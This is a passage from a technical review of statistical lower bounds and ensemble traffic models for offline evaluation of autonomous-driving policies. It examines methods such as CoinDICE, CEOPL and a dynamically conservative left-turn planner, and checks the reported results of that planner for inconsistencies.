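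These results do not carry over to collisions. When a small sample misses a few very high values, its average is too low, which errs on the side of caution. A collision is a very low value, so a sample that misses it has an average that is too high, as happened with the 20 clean turns.

#### What the guarantee covers

The user sets a minimum performance and a tolerance $\delta$. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy whose true performance is below the minimum is then at most $\delta$. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

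Testing two policies on the same data and returning one that passed could raise the error rate to $2\delta$, so Thomas and colleagues split the data. Their algorithm uses one fifth of the drives to choose a single candidate, then tests that candidate once on the other four fifths. During the search, it also predicts whether a candidate would pass a test with that many drives.

The guarantee is frequentist. If every candidate policy were bad, at most 5 percent would pass at $\delta = 0.05$, but every policy that passed would be bad.

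The bound also assumes that future driving conditions resemble those in the recorded drives. Thomas and colleagues warn that it becomes approximate if the environment changes, for example when a junction gets a new layout. They measure performance as an average over all starting situations, which can hide poor performance in a rare one. A planner that needs a bound for the junction ahead therefore needs recorded drives from similar junctions.

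The method was tested on a small grid world, on advertising data from a Fortune 20 company, and on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In Mountain Car, with the concentration inequality, no new policy passed with 50 drives, but improvements did with 900. Keeping the new policy close to the old one cut this to 400. With the bootstrap, improvements could pass with as few as 50. The rate of wrongly passed policies was below 0.6 percent in Mountain Car and zero in the other two problems. These error rates come from an incremental version that reuses its test data, which slightly weakens the formal guarantee.

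### CoinDICE: one ratio instead of a hundred

Dai, Nachum and colleagues, in *CoinDICE*, avoid the product of ratios altogether. Their method compares how much of its time the candidate would spend in each situation with how often the data contain it. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the ratio is

$$\rho(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)},$$

where $d_\pi$ is the share of discounted time that the candidate would spend taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d_D$ is the share of recorded steps with that combination. Multiplying each recorded reward by its ratio and averaging gives the candidate's value, up to a constant factor. A drive of 100 steps now has 100 separate ratios that the method never multiplies together.

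The candidate has not driven, so nobody can observe $d_\pi$, but it must satisfy a balance condition. With discounting, the time spent in a situation must equal the share of drives that start there plus the share that arrive there from the previous step. CoinDICE looks for ratios that satisfy this condition in the recorded steps. It does not need the recording policy's probabilities, so it could in principle use recordings of human driving.

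CoinDICE computes an interval by varying how much each recorded step counts. It considers every reweighting within a set distance of equal weights and finds the candidate's lowest and highest values under any of them. The permitted distance shrinks as data accumulate. CoinDICE solves only two optimisation problems, one for each end of the interval, whereas a bootstrap draws similar reweightings at random and solves the whole problem again for each draw.

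Dai and colleagues prove that the interval reaches its stated confidence as the number of recorded steps grows without limit. They also derive a correction for finite data, but they find that it can be too cautious and run their experiments without it.

One test used a simple choice between two options, with datasets of 50, 100 and 200 samples and 200 repetitions of each experiment. The intervals contained the true value about as often as intended and were narrower than those from the bootstrap, the t-test or the empirical Bernstein inequality. The advantage was larger in two small simulated worlds, FrozenLake and Taxi, where runs lasted 100 and 500 steps.

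Coverage was worse for Reacher, a simulated robot arm, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of solving the optimisation exactly. The test was also lenient, because they used the median of many networks trained on the recorded data as the "true" value, so an error common to all the networks would not show up. Reacher is the closest of their tests to driving, because its states are continuous and the method needs a neural network.

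CoinDICE solves the problem of long drives, but it also leaves unsolved the problem of collisions missing from the data. If 20 recorded drives each have a return of 10, any reweighted average of those returns is 10, so both ends of the interval would be 10.

### Testing a policy while it learns

Engineers also need to know when a policy in training is good enough to replace the current one. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) studies this problem using data from an unknown policy, with no access to the environment. In each round, the paper's procedure, CEOPL, adds part of a new batch of drives to the training data and uses the rest to compute a lower bound for the updated policy. If the bound exceeds the average return in the data, the policy is ready to deploy. Otherwise, the procedure repeats with more drives.

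Most of each batch went into the test because a tight bound needs more data than a policy update. In Mountain Car, each round had 20 drives for training and 280 for testing. In Pendulum, where a controller must swing a pendulum upright, each round had 100 for training and 400 for testing. Each experiment ran for ten rounds. Training drives accumulated from round to round, but every test used new drives.

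The bound came from a bootstrap. With 2,000 resamples and $\delta = 0.05$, they computed the policy's value on each resample, sorted the results and took the 100th lowest. They compared three ways to compute the value:

- Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of drives. This reduces the variance at the price of some bias.
- The model-based estimator learns a model of the environment from the data and runs the policy in it.
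- The weighted doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses importance weights to correct their errors.

Because the simulators were known, each bound could be compared with the policy's true value. The table gives the average gap between the two over all rounds and 40 runs. Each column is for one learning algorithm. Behaviour cloning only imitates the recorded actions.

| Value estimator | Mountain Car: behaviour cloning | Mountain Car: BCQ | Mountain Car: Double DQN | Pendulum: behaviour cloning | Pendulum: BCQ | Pendulum: BEAR |
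|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 28.7 | 43.7 | 49.0 | 268.5 | 602.5 | 432.2 |
| Model-based | 22.7 | 13.6 | 7.9 | 33.5 | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.6 | 12.8 | 6.2 | 161.1 | 307.1 | 54.8 |

Weighted importance sampling was the most accurate estimator for behaviour cloning, which stays near the recording policy. However, it never showed that a learned policy had overtaken the recording policy, although several had. The other two estimators did, and for Double DQN in Mountain Car they did so in the fourth round, after 1,200 drives. A bound can therefore be safe but useless if it keeps better policies from ever being deployed.

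Abdelwahed and colleagues report that the bounds in Mountain Car were too high in at most about 5 percent of cases, with two slight exceptions. This check is coarse because 5 percent of 40 runs is only two runs, and even a method with no errors in 40 runs could have a true error rate of 7.2 percent.

Another test of CEOPL used the records of 19,418 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. Weighted importance sampling put the learned treatment policy slightly ahead of the clinicians on average, but its lower bound did not show an improvement. The model-based estimator, which had done well in the simulators, detected no improvement because the patients' condition was too hard to model. With the doubly robust estimator, both the average and the bound rose during training. Nobody knows the policy's true value, so the data cannot show which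 estimator is right.

There were too few patients for a new test set each time, so all 20 evaluations used the same one. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a multiple-testing problem.

### The highest of ten bounds

The same problem arises when a planner picks the highest of $m$ bounds. If ten manoeuvres are equally good and each has its own independent data, the highest bound is too high with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent.

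Dividing the tolerance among the candidates, at $\delta/m$ each, corrects this because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{at least one bound is too high}) \;\le\; m\cdot\frac{\delta}{m} = \delta.$$

This holds even when the candidates share data and their errors are related. The highest bound is then valid too, whichever candidate it belongs to.

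Correcting for ten candidates increases Hoeffding's margin by a third, which lowers the bound for the 20 immediate turns from −129.6 to −175.6. Under the exact limit, the car would need 550 clean turns instead of 338 before turning immediately ranked above waiting. In the normal approximation, $z$ rises from 1.645 to 2.576, so getting the same margin takes about two and a half times as many drives. The correction doesn't change that approximation for the 20 clean turns, because their spread is zero.

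The number of drives needed rises slowly with the number of candidates. When the recorded drives contain no collisions, ten candidates need about 1.8 times as many drives as one candidate for the same upper limit on the collision risk, and a hundred need about 2.5 times as many.

Splitting the data as Thomas and colleagues do can give a higher bound. If four of every five immediate turns go into a single final test, the test has 16 clean turns and gives a bound of −77.1, compared with −108.7 for all 20 turns at the corrected tolerance. Splitting gives the higher bound when there are three or more candidates. However, it leaves only a fifth of the data for choosing between them. If the chosen candidate fails the test, testing the runner-up on the same drives brings back the multiple-testing problem. Splitting suits a choice between whole policies before deployment better than a choice between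 manoeuvres every tenth of a second.

In their left-turn paper, Zhou and colleagues choose the highest of ten bounds without dividing the tolerance among the bounds. They can do this because all ten come from the same set of traffic models.

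## Estimating the bound with an ensemble of traffic models

Reweighting 20 collision-free drives cannot produce a collision, but a simulation with a learned traffic model can, because the model predicts where other road users will be and may place one in the car's path. In their left-turn paper, Zhou and colleagues train several traffic models, simulate each candidate policy in all of them, and use the policy's lowest average return across the models as its bound.

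An ensemble is a group of models of the same kind that are trained separately. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) had already proposed that a car should judge each plan by the ensemble member that scores it lowest, although the score measured how well the plan matched recorded driving instead of its reward. In *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (2022), Zhou, Cao and others used an ensemble of trajectory predictors to estimate uncertainty in long-tail cases.

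### From recorded drives to a lowest average

The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw $n$ new datasets from the recorded drives. Each has as many drives as the original, picked at random with replacement, so some drives appear several times and roughly a third do not appear at all. This is the bootstrap, which *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) credits to Efron in 1979.
2. Train one traffic model on each dataset, starting from different random parameters. Each model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Given the present state, it outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve for the next state of the surrounding road users.
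3. Simulate the candidate policy in every model. The traffic model supplies the other road users' movements, known equations supply the car's own, and the reward function scores each step. The resulting state is the input for the next step.
4. Average the returns of the simulated drives within each model.
5. Take the lowest of the $n$ averages.

If $G(\omega_{ik})$ is the return of the $k$-th of $j$ simulated drives in model $i$, the bound is

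$$V^L_\pi(s, D) = \min_{i=1,\dots,n}\; \frac1j \sum_{k=1}^{j} G(\omega_{ik}).$$

Zhou and colleagues write "arg min" in the corresponding equation, which would return the worst traffic model instead of the policy's value under it. Their later equation for choosing an action uses the plain minimum. Their overview also has the planner choose the action with the maximum "long-tail" rate, which makes sense only if the rate is the bound and not its negative.

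### Averaging within a model, taking the minimum across models

Suppose five traffic models give the following results for the left turn, where a clean immediate turn returns 10, a clean wait returns 6 and a collision returns −500. The figures are invented.

| Traffic model | Collision risk when turning at once | Average return for turning at once | Average return for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10 | 6 |
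| B | 0% | 10 | 6 |
| C | 0.2% | 9.0 | 6 |
| D | 0.4% | 8.0 | 6 |
| E | 2% | −0.2 | 6 |

The lowest average for turning at once is −0.2, so the planner waits. Now suppose that the true risk is 0.4 percent and that much more data brings all five models close to it. Every average for turning at once, and therefore the minimum, is then about 8, so the planner turns. One turn in 250 still ends in a collision. This randomness still lowers each average by 2 points, but the models no longer disagree.

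A planner could also average across the five models, which gives 7.3 and favours turning at once. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes this approach. It treats the ensemble as an approximate Bayesian distribution that weights each model equally, and notes that the average is never more pessimistic than the minimum.

The two kinds of uncertainty can be reliably separated only if each model runs enough simulated drives. Suppose all five models have a collision risk of exactly 0.4 percent, but each simulates only 100 drives. There is an 87 percent chance that at least one model produces a collision, which lowers its average to 4.9 or less. The planner would wait because of chance in the sampling, even though the models all have the same collision risk.

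For a single prediction, such as the position of an oncoming car one second from now, the separation has a simple formula. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) splits the ensemble's total variance into two terms:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(\mu_i)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

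If five models predict mean positions of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 metres, each with a variance of 4, the aleatoric part is 4 and the epistemic part, which is the variance of the means, is 2. More data would reduce only the epistemic part. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) uses the spread of the means in the same way to model traffic with both human-driven and automated vehicles.

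### What the models have to get right

The traffic models only have to learn how other road users move. Zhou and colleagues assume that the car's own dynamics are known, since engineers can measure them without any traffic around. Their assumption that other road users do not respond to the car's current action covers only the next step, and it splits the transition into two factors:

$$T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) = T(s^{e}_{t+1}\mid s^{e}_t,a_t)\; T(s^{s}_{t+1}\mid s_t).$$

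Here $e$ marks the car and the superscript $s$ marks the surrounding road users. The second factor is less restrictive than it looks, because it depends on the whole present state, including the car's position and speed. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so a simulated driver can still brake for the car one step after it starts to pull out. But the models can learn this reaction only from recordings in which a car did pull out. (In the experiment, the networks took the car's candidate action as an input anyway, although the equation gives them no use for it.)

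The last assumption is that the set of models contains the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. An ensemble of five neural networks never satisfies this, because none of them will match real traffic exactly. The bound can still hold as long as at least one network's estimate of the policy's value is no higher than the true value.

Even the weaker condition can fail if all the members share an error. Zhou and colleagues assume that the network is flexible enough to fit real traffic, given enough data, but their example network predicts a single bell curve at each step. If half of oncoming drivers go straight and half turn off, the curve centres on a course between the two, which hardly anyone drives. Every member would make this mistake, so comparing them would not reveal it. Zhou and colleagues note that other probabilistic models would also work in their scheme, and some can represent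 two separate courses.

### How much confidence five models give

No step of the algorithm sets $\delta$. Zhou and colleagues explain that a larger $n$ makes the guarantee stricter, but they do not convert $n$ into a confidence level. A symmetry argument, which is not in their paper, does so for an ideal case. Suppose the policy's true value is one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the members' values. Each of the $n+1$ numbers is then equally likely to be the lowest, so

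$$P(\text{true value lies below all } n \text{ members}) = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This is about 17 percent for five models, 9 percent for ten and 5 percent for 19. A confidence level of 99 percent would take 99 models. Five models were enough to avoid collisions in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, but by this argument they give 83 percent confidence, below the usual 95 percent. The planner could have used 19, since it still made ten decisions a second with 20 models on a computer with a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

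Taking the minimum also ties the confidence level to the number of models, so adding models to steady the estimate makes the planner more cautious. Taking a low percentile avoids this. The fifth-lowest of 99 averages gives the same 95 percent confidence level as the lowest of 19 and depends less on a single outlier model. Abdelwahed and colleagues' bound is a low percentile of this kind, the 100th lowest of 2,000 resamples.

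Choosing among ten manoeuvres weakens the guarantee further if the true model is merely another draw from the same distribution as the ensemble. If the manoeuvres share a set of models that contains the true one, the bound still holds for whichever is chosen. Suppose the true model is another draw, and the ten manoeuvres are equally good, with values that vary independently from one model to the next. The true value of the manoeuvre with the highest bound is then lower than its value under all five models 43 percent of the time, or 14 percent with 19 models. In practice, the same oncoming car threatens most of the manoeuvres, so their values tend to rise and fall together, which brings the error rates back towards 17 and 5 percent.

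Zhou and colleagues checked the bound in their simulator. They estimated the true value in each of the 300 test cases from repeated drives, and the bound was below the estimate in every case, usually by a small margin. An error rate of 17 percent would have produced about 50 failures if the cases had been independent. But the cases shared one set of training data, so the result is only weak evidence of how often the bound would fail with other data. The car also followed the usual highest-average rule during these drives, so the check did not test the effect of picking the highest bound.

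### Behaviour that nobody recorded

Resampling reflects uncertainty about how common a behaviour is only if the behaviour occurs in the data. Suppose one of 20 recorded oncoming drivers sped up to close the gap. There is a 78 percent chance that at least one of five resamples includes that driver two or more times. The model trained on that resample will treat such drivers as at least twice as common as they were in the data. If none of the 20 drivers sped up, no resample will include one who did, however many the engineers draw.

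Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as a general weakness of the bootstrap, which cannot represent uncertainty that does not come from the observed data. Where data are missing, the models can disagree only because their networks started from different random parameters and therefore extrapolate differently. This disagreement can still indicate where data are scarce. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the models' predictions nearly coincided in a case with 218 training episodes and scattered widely in one with 17.

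But the models' predictions are not guaranteed to vary widely enough, or to include the dangerous behaviour. Osband and colleagues point out that if every recorded reward is zero, all members of a bootstrap ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in unvisited states. Similarly, if every recorded oncoming car held its speed, all five traffic models might predict constant speed at a junction where drivers often accelerate. Zhou and colleagues restrict predictions to positions that a vehicle can reach, which removes impossible movements but does not add possible ones that the models failed to predict.

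Osband and colleagues propose adding a fixed random network to each member of the ensemble. Training adjusts only the original network, until the sum of the two fits the data. The members agree where there are data but differ elsewhere because their fixed networks differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference. Their deep-learning experiments tested it on networks that estimate values, not on traffic models.

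*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) also finds that these fixed networks, called prior functions, considerably improve an ensemble's predictions. Resampling helps further when some inputs are much noisier than others, but it adds no significant benefit when the noise is even and the prior functions are well tuned. Traffic is much less predictable at a junction than on an empty road, so a driving planner would probably gain from both prior functions and resampling.

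### Whether the disagreement is the right size

The $1/(n+1)$ argument relies on the members' values being spread as widely as the real uncertainty. If both follow bell curves with the same centre, but the ensemble's curve is only half as wide as it should be, the true value lies below all five members 29 percent of the time and below all 19 members 19 percent of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5 percent by adding members would take well over a thousand members. Widening the spread would take less computation, but engineers first have to know how much too narrow it is.

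Opinions differ on how reliable ensembles are. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites studies in which ensembles were better calibrated than the alternatives, meaning their predicted uncertainty matched their actual errors more closely. It also warns that predicted uncertainty may be wrong where data coverage is limited. *UNIQ* (2026) calls disagreement among ensemble members a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty but adds that its scale depends on the task, so the method rescales it.

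Experiments with simulated robots show that disagreement is fairly good at ranking predictions by reliability. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the rank correlation between an ensemble's spread and its true error, where 1 means the same order. On recordings from other policies, the correlation was 0.82 for a running robot and 0.79 for a hopping one. They then selected policies whose simulated returns were far above their real ones because the policies had exploited errors in the model. The correlation stayed at 0.79 for the hopping robot but fell to 0.61 for the running one. A planner that searches for the best manoeuvre can exploit model errors in the same way.

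A lower bound depends on the size of the ensemble's spread, so a spread that only ranks the errors correctly is not enough. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested both ranking and size on data from a four-legged robot, using the ensemble from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025). The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90 over 100 steps, which is equivalent to a ten-second drive at ten steps a second. But only 4.6 percent of the errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's prediction, compared with 68 percent for a calibrated bell curve.

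Two design choices account for part of this gap. The five members share most of their network, and each receives the average prediction of all five as its next input, which prevents their differences from building up. Singh also tested other designs:

| Ensemble | Input at each step | Test trajectories | Errors within one standard deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, five members with shared layers | Average of all members | 20 | 4.6% |
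| Original, five members with shared layers | Member's own prediction | 20 | 33% |
| Rebuilt, five members with shared layers | Member's own prediction | 20, held out of training | 42% |
| Three separately trained members | Member's own prediction | 20, held out of training | 48% |
| Five separately trained members | Member's own prediction | 4, held out of training | 60% |

Zhou and colleagues train their models separately and simulate the policy in each one, so their method is closest to those in the last two rows. Even in those rows the spread was too small, and the 60 percent comes from only four trajectories. These figures describe the predicted movements of one robot with one gait, so they do not apply directly to the value of a driving policy.

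Singh also tried to correct the spread by multiplying it by a factor. A single factor did not work for the original ensemble, because the factor needed rose from 6.6 after one step to 31 after 100. Using a separate factor for each number of steps brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to its target, but after 100 steps only 84 percent of errors were within two standard deviations, instead of 95 percent. Large errors were more common than in a normal distribution, which is a problem for a bound that depends on rare bad cases. The correction gave mixed results on data held out of training. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring how an ensemble's coverage changes as simulations get longer, since accuracy over one step cannot establish safety.

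*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found an additional problem in models that compress camera images into an abstract internal state and simulate from there. Simulations that started in an unfamiliar state tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The ensemble's disagreement then fell while the simulation moved further from reality, and the predicted returns could be too high. For comparison, the paper tested an ensemble that worked directly from positions and velocities, as the traffic models of Zhou and colleagues do. It became unstable in unfamiliar states but also showed high uncertainty. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) likewise found that disagreement in an image-based model ranked errors well only near the training data.

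*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) provides large-scale evidence from driving, though for a different method. It measures epistemic uncertainty with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and compares the outputs. Across 113,000 simulated episodes, the failure rate rose from 1.01 percent in the least uncertain tenth to 14.96 percent in the most uncertain tenth. A fitted curve converted uncertainty into a failure probability, and its predictions differed from the observed rates on new maps by 1.4 percentage points on average. That is a good result overall but too coarse for the least uncertain tenth, where the error could exceed the failure rate. Dropout also has a weakness that the bootstrap avoids. Osband and colleagues prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the entire dataset leaves the spread of the outputs unchanged,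 so 20 drives and 1,000 copies of those drives give the same uncertainty estimate.

Corrections fitted on familiar data may not hold in long-tail cases. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) trained a predictor on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. Calibration errors were generally larger than when the training and test data came from the same source. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) corrects its ensembles with conformal prediction, which widens the predicted regions until they contain the required share of known outcomes. Singh notes that the guarantee behind such corrections requires the calibration data and the new cases to be interchangeable. Long-tail cases, by definition, have few or no counterparts in the calibration data.

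All these tests concern predicted movements or failures, but a planner must choose the better policy. Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022) built a benchmark for comparing policies from seven simulated mazes and robots in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*. For each query, the system predicts which of two policies will collect more reward from given starting states, and it may decline to answer when its confidence is low. They tested several ways to get that confidence from ensembles of learned models, but most of the variations brought no large or consistent improvement.

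## A planner that picks the manoeuvre with the highest bound

In their left-turn paper, Zhou and colleagues use the bound in a planner that chooses a manoeuvre ten times a second. They call it the dynamically conservative planner (DCP) because it has no fixed safety margin. Where data are plentiful, the car drives almost as fast as it would under the usual rule, but it slows down or stops where the bounds for the faster manoeuvres fall.

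### From the traffic situation to an action

In each cycle, the planner works through these steps:

1. It draws the nine candidate curves and adds braking as the tenth candidate. Each curve is a fifth-degree polynomial that connects the car's present motion to a target at the end of a fixed horizon. Its six coefficients are just enough to match position, speed and acceleration at both ends.
2. It simulates each candidate in every traffic model of the ensemble and keeps the lowest average return as the candidate's bound.
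3. It picks the candidate with the highest bound.
4. A controller steers the car along the chosen curve for a tenth of a second, and the cycle starts again with the new traffic situation.

The reward for each step has three running costs and a penalty:

$$r_t = -k_j J_t - k_p\,|d_t| - k_v\,|v_t - v_{\text{target}}| - 500 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{collision}].$$

$J_t$ is the squared jerk summed over the step, $d_t$ is the distance from the reference path, and $v_{\text{target}}$ is 30 km/h. The weights are 0.1 for jerk and 1 for distance from the path.

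An invented example shows how the planner can be more or less cautious. Assume $k_v$ is 1 point per metre per second, the horizon is three seconds, and the car reaches its target speed at once. Over 30 steps, the penalty is then zero for driving at 30 km/h, 125 points for driving at 15 km/h and 250 points for standing still. The percentages are the collision risks in the worst traffic model.

| Manoeuvre | Much data: risk | Bound | Some data: risk | Bound | Little data: risk | Bound |
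|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5% | −2.5 | 30% | −150 | 70% | −350 |
| 15 km/h | 0% | −125 | 2% | −135 | 40% | −325 |
| Brake | 0% | −250 | 0% | −250 | 0% | −250 |

The planner drives at full speed when it has a lot of data, drives at half speed when it has some, and brakes when it has little. With these weights, braking ranks above the slow curve only when the slow curve's collision risk under the worst model is above 25 percent. The paper's parameter list has no value for $k_v$ or for the horizon, so the risk at which the tested planner stops is unknown.

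The simulated car follows its curve to the end of the horizon, but the actual car replans after a tenth of a second. The bound therefore does not account for the chance to brake later, so creeping forward can look more dangerous than it is. The bound also applies to the value of following one curve, and does not directly cover a planner that follows the beginnings of many curves in succession.

### The left-turn test

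The 300 test cases all take place at one simulated junction. They differ in the other vehicles' starting positions, starting speeds (up to 20 km/h) and planned turns. Each planner drove every case 50 times, for 15,000 drives per planner. The simulator's built-in driving model determined how the other vehicles reacted to the car.

Zhou and colleagues compared DCP with other planners that choose from the same ten manoeuvres. One maximises expected reward with a single traffic model, which makes it identical to DCP with an ensemble of one. Another is always conservative and avoids every position that another vehicle could physically reach. The researchers also ran planners with fixed margins between these two extremes but did not tabulate their results.

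| Planner | Drives without a collision | Mean speed, all cases (m/s) | Mean speed, long-tail cases (m/s) | Mean speed, typical cases (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | 96.57% | 4.953 | 4.562 | 5.247 |
| Always conservative | 100% | 1.019 | 0.798 | 2.849 |
| DCP with five traffic models | 100% | 3.951 | 1.571 | 4.947 |

In typical cases, DCP was 6 percent slower than the expected-reward planner, and neither had a collision. In long-tail cases, it was 66 percent slower but avoided all of the expected-reward planner's collisions.

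In the case with 218 training episodes, the traffic models nearly agreed, and DCP chose the same efficient manoeuvre as the expected-reward planner. The always-conservative planner slowed down and gave way towards the right side of the road. In the case with 17 episodes, the models disagreed and DCP braked. The expected-reward planner tried to pass the other vehicle by keeping slightly to the right, and collided. The two cases have different traffic arrangements, so they do not isolate the effect of the amount of data. Training on 17 and then 218 episodes of the same case would isolate it.

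### Zero collisions in 15,000 drives

15,000 drives without a collision give an upper limit of 0.02 percent, or one turn in 5,000, on the collision risk at 95 percent confidence, by the formula that Carter and Woolson use for clean records. But the formula assumes independent drives, and the 50 drives of each case share the same starting positions, speeds and intentions, differing only in the simulator's randomness. If the drives in each case nearly always end the same way, the test has only 300 independent results, and the limit rises to about 1 percent.

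Even the 1 percent applies only to turns like those in the test, because all 300 cases come from one junction with slow traffic. An ensemble trained on other recordings might also have missed a danger that this one happened to detect.

Zhou and colleagues also excluded cases in which no action could have prevented a collision, but did not say how many there were. They assumed that a planner that avoids every reachable position can avoid failure in unexpected cases. The scores therefore cover only avoidable collisions, and the always-conservative planner's 100 percent is partly a result of how they set up the problem.

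The evidence that DCP was safer than the expected-reward planner is much stronger. The expected-reward planner's score corresponds to about 515 collisions, which must come from at least 11 different cases because each case had only 50 drives. DCP had no collisions in any of those cases. Even if each case counts only once, the chance of all 11 going against the expected-reward planner would be 1 in 2,048 if the two planners were equally safe, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

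### Speeds that do not fit together

The overall speeds do not match the speeds for the two groups of cases. An overall mean must lie between the means of its two groups, and its position shows the weight of each. The share of long-tail cases is

$$w = \frac{v_{\text{typical}} - v_{\text{all}}}{v_{\text{typical}} - v_{\text{long-tail}}}.$$

This gives a share of 43 percent for the expected-reward planner, 89 percent for the always-conservative one and 30 percent for DCP. These shares should be equal, because all three planners drove the same 300 cases. The expected-reward planner's collision figures imply a different share again, 57 percent. Rounding errors are far too small to explain these gaps.

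Perhaps the overall figures are averages over driving time, so that slow drives count for more. That would fit the always-conservative planner's results. But DCP was slower than the expected-reward planner in long-tail cases, which should have raised its share above 43 percent instead of lowering it to 30. Zhou and colleagues may instead have sorted the cases separately for each planner, since the estimate they used for sorting depends on the policy. The columns for the two groups would then compare planners on different cases, but the expected-reward planner's speeds and collisions would still be inconsistent with each other.

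The mismatch affects the main result. DCP appears 3.9 times as fast as the always-conservative planner overall, but it was only 2.0 times as fast in long-tail cases and 1.7 times as fast in typical ones. If both planners faced the same mix of cases, the overall ratio must lie between those last two figures. So if the group speeds are right, DCP was a little less than twice as fast overall.

How much caution slows DCP is also uncertain. Based on the overall speeds, DCP was 20 percent slower than the expected-reward planner. But if 57 percent of the cases were long-tail, as the collision figures suggest, it would be about 38 percent slower based on the speeds for each group.

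### More models, less speed

The number of traffic models changes the result considerably. The first row is the expected-reward planner.

| Traffic models | Drives without a collision | Mean speed (m/s) | Change in speed from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.57% | 4.953 | none |
| 2 | 99.2% | 4.569 | −8% |
| 5 | 100% | 3.951 | −20% |
| 10 | 100% | 3.398 | −31% |
| 15 | 100% | 3.205 | −35% |
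| 20 | 100% | 3.186 | −36% |

Adding a second model removed about three quarters of the collisions and reduced speed by 8 percent. Going from five models to 20 reduced speed by another 19 percent without measurably improving safety, because there were already no collisions with five. Most of the loss in speed comes before ten models, but speed still falls by 6 percent between ten and 20. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless write that performance does not change significantly beyond ten models.

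The main result uses an ensemble of five models, the fastest in the table that had no collisions. The reported speed is therefore somewhat optimistic, because the same 300 cases are used both to show that five models are enough and to measure their performance. Five models also give only about 83 percent confidence by the symmetry argument for ensembles, and reaching 95 percent requires 19 models. With 20 models, the car averaged 3.186 m/s, 36 percent slower than the expected-reward planner.

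The group's earlier planner, in *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, also gave up speed for safety on a similar left turn. Going from one prediction model to ten raised the share of safe plans from 98.09 to 99.65 percent and lowered the mean planned speed from 6.89 to 5.63 m/s. In the 10 percent of cases with the most data, the speed fell only from 6.38 to 6.27 m/s, which supports the claim that the method slows the car mainly where data are sparse.

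But ten models did not eliminate collisions in that test, possibly because the earlier planner gave every predicted collision an infinite cost. If each curve collides in at least one model, all the costs are infinite and the planner cannot rank a slight risk below a near-certain crash. DCP's finite penalty avoids this, and its list of candidates always includes braking. The models in the earlier ensemble were also all trained on the full dataset, without resampling. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

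The comparison with the expected-reward planner also mixes two changes, because DCP uses five models instead of one and takes the lowest of their averages. A planner that averaged over all five might have avoided many of the same collisions at a higher speed, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* makes this comparison for a planner that imitates recorded driving. The tests included roundabouts, hills and unusually angled turns, none of which were in the training town. The table gives the number of drives that reached the destination without an infraction, calculated from the published percentages.

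| Scene | Drives | Single model | Average over the ensemble | Worst model in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 52 | 59 | 61 |
| Hills | 40 | 28 | 39 | 35 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 10 | 19 | 21 |
| Total | 160 | 90 | 117 | 117 |

Both ways of using the ensemble did much better than a single model and tied with each other overall. These planners imitated CARLA's rule-based autopilot and had no 500-point penalty for collisions, so the tie may not hold for DCP. The tie is still a reason to doubt that all of DCP's improvement comes from taking the minimum.

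### Stalling

A car that brakes whenever it is unsure can avoid collisions by never completing the turn. In the left-turn test, a drive ended when the car finished, collided or stood still for a long time. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many drives ended in a standstill. They call their safety measure a non-collision rate, which would count a stalled car as safe, but they also describe it as the share of drives in which the car safely finishes the task. Under the second description, a score of 100 percent would mean that DCP never stalled. That is hard to reconcile with their plot of planned speeds, which shows zero speed in the riskiest cases.

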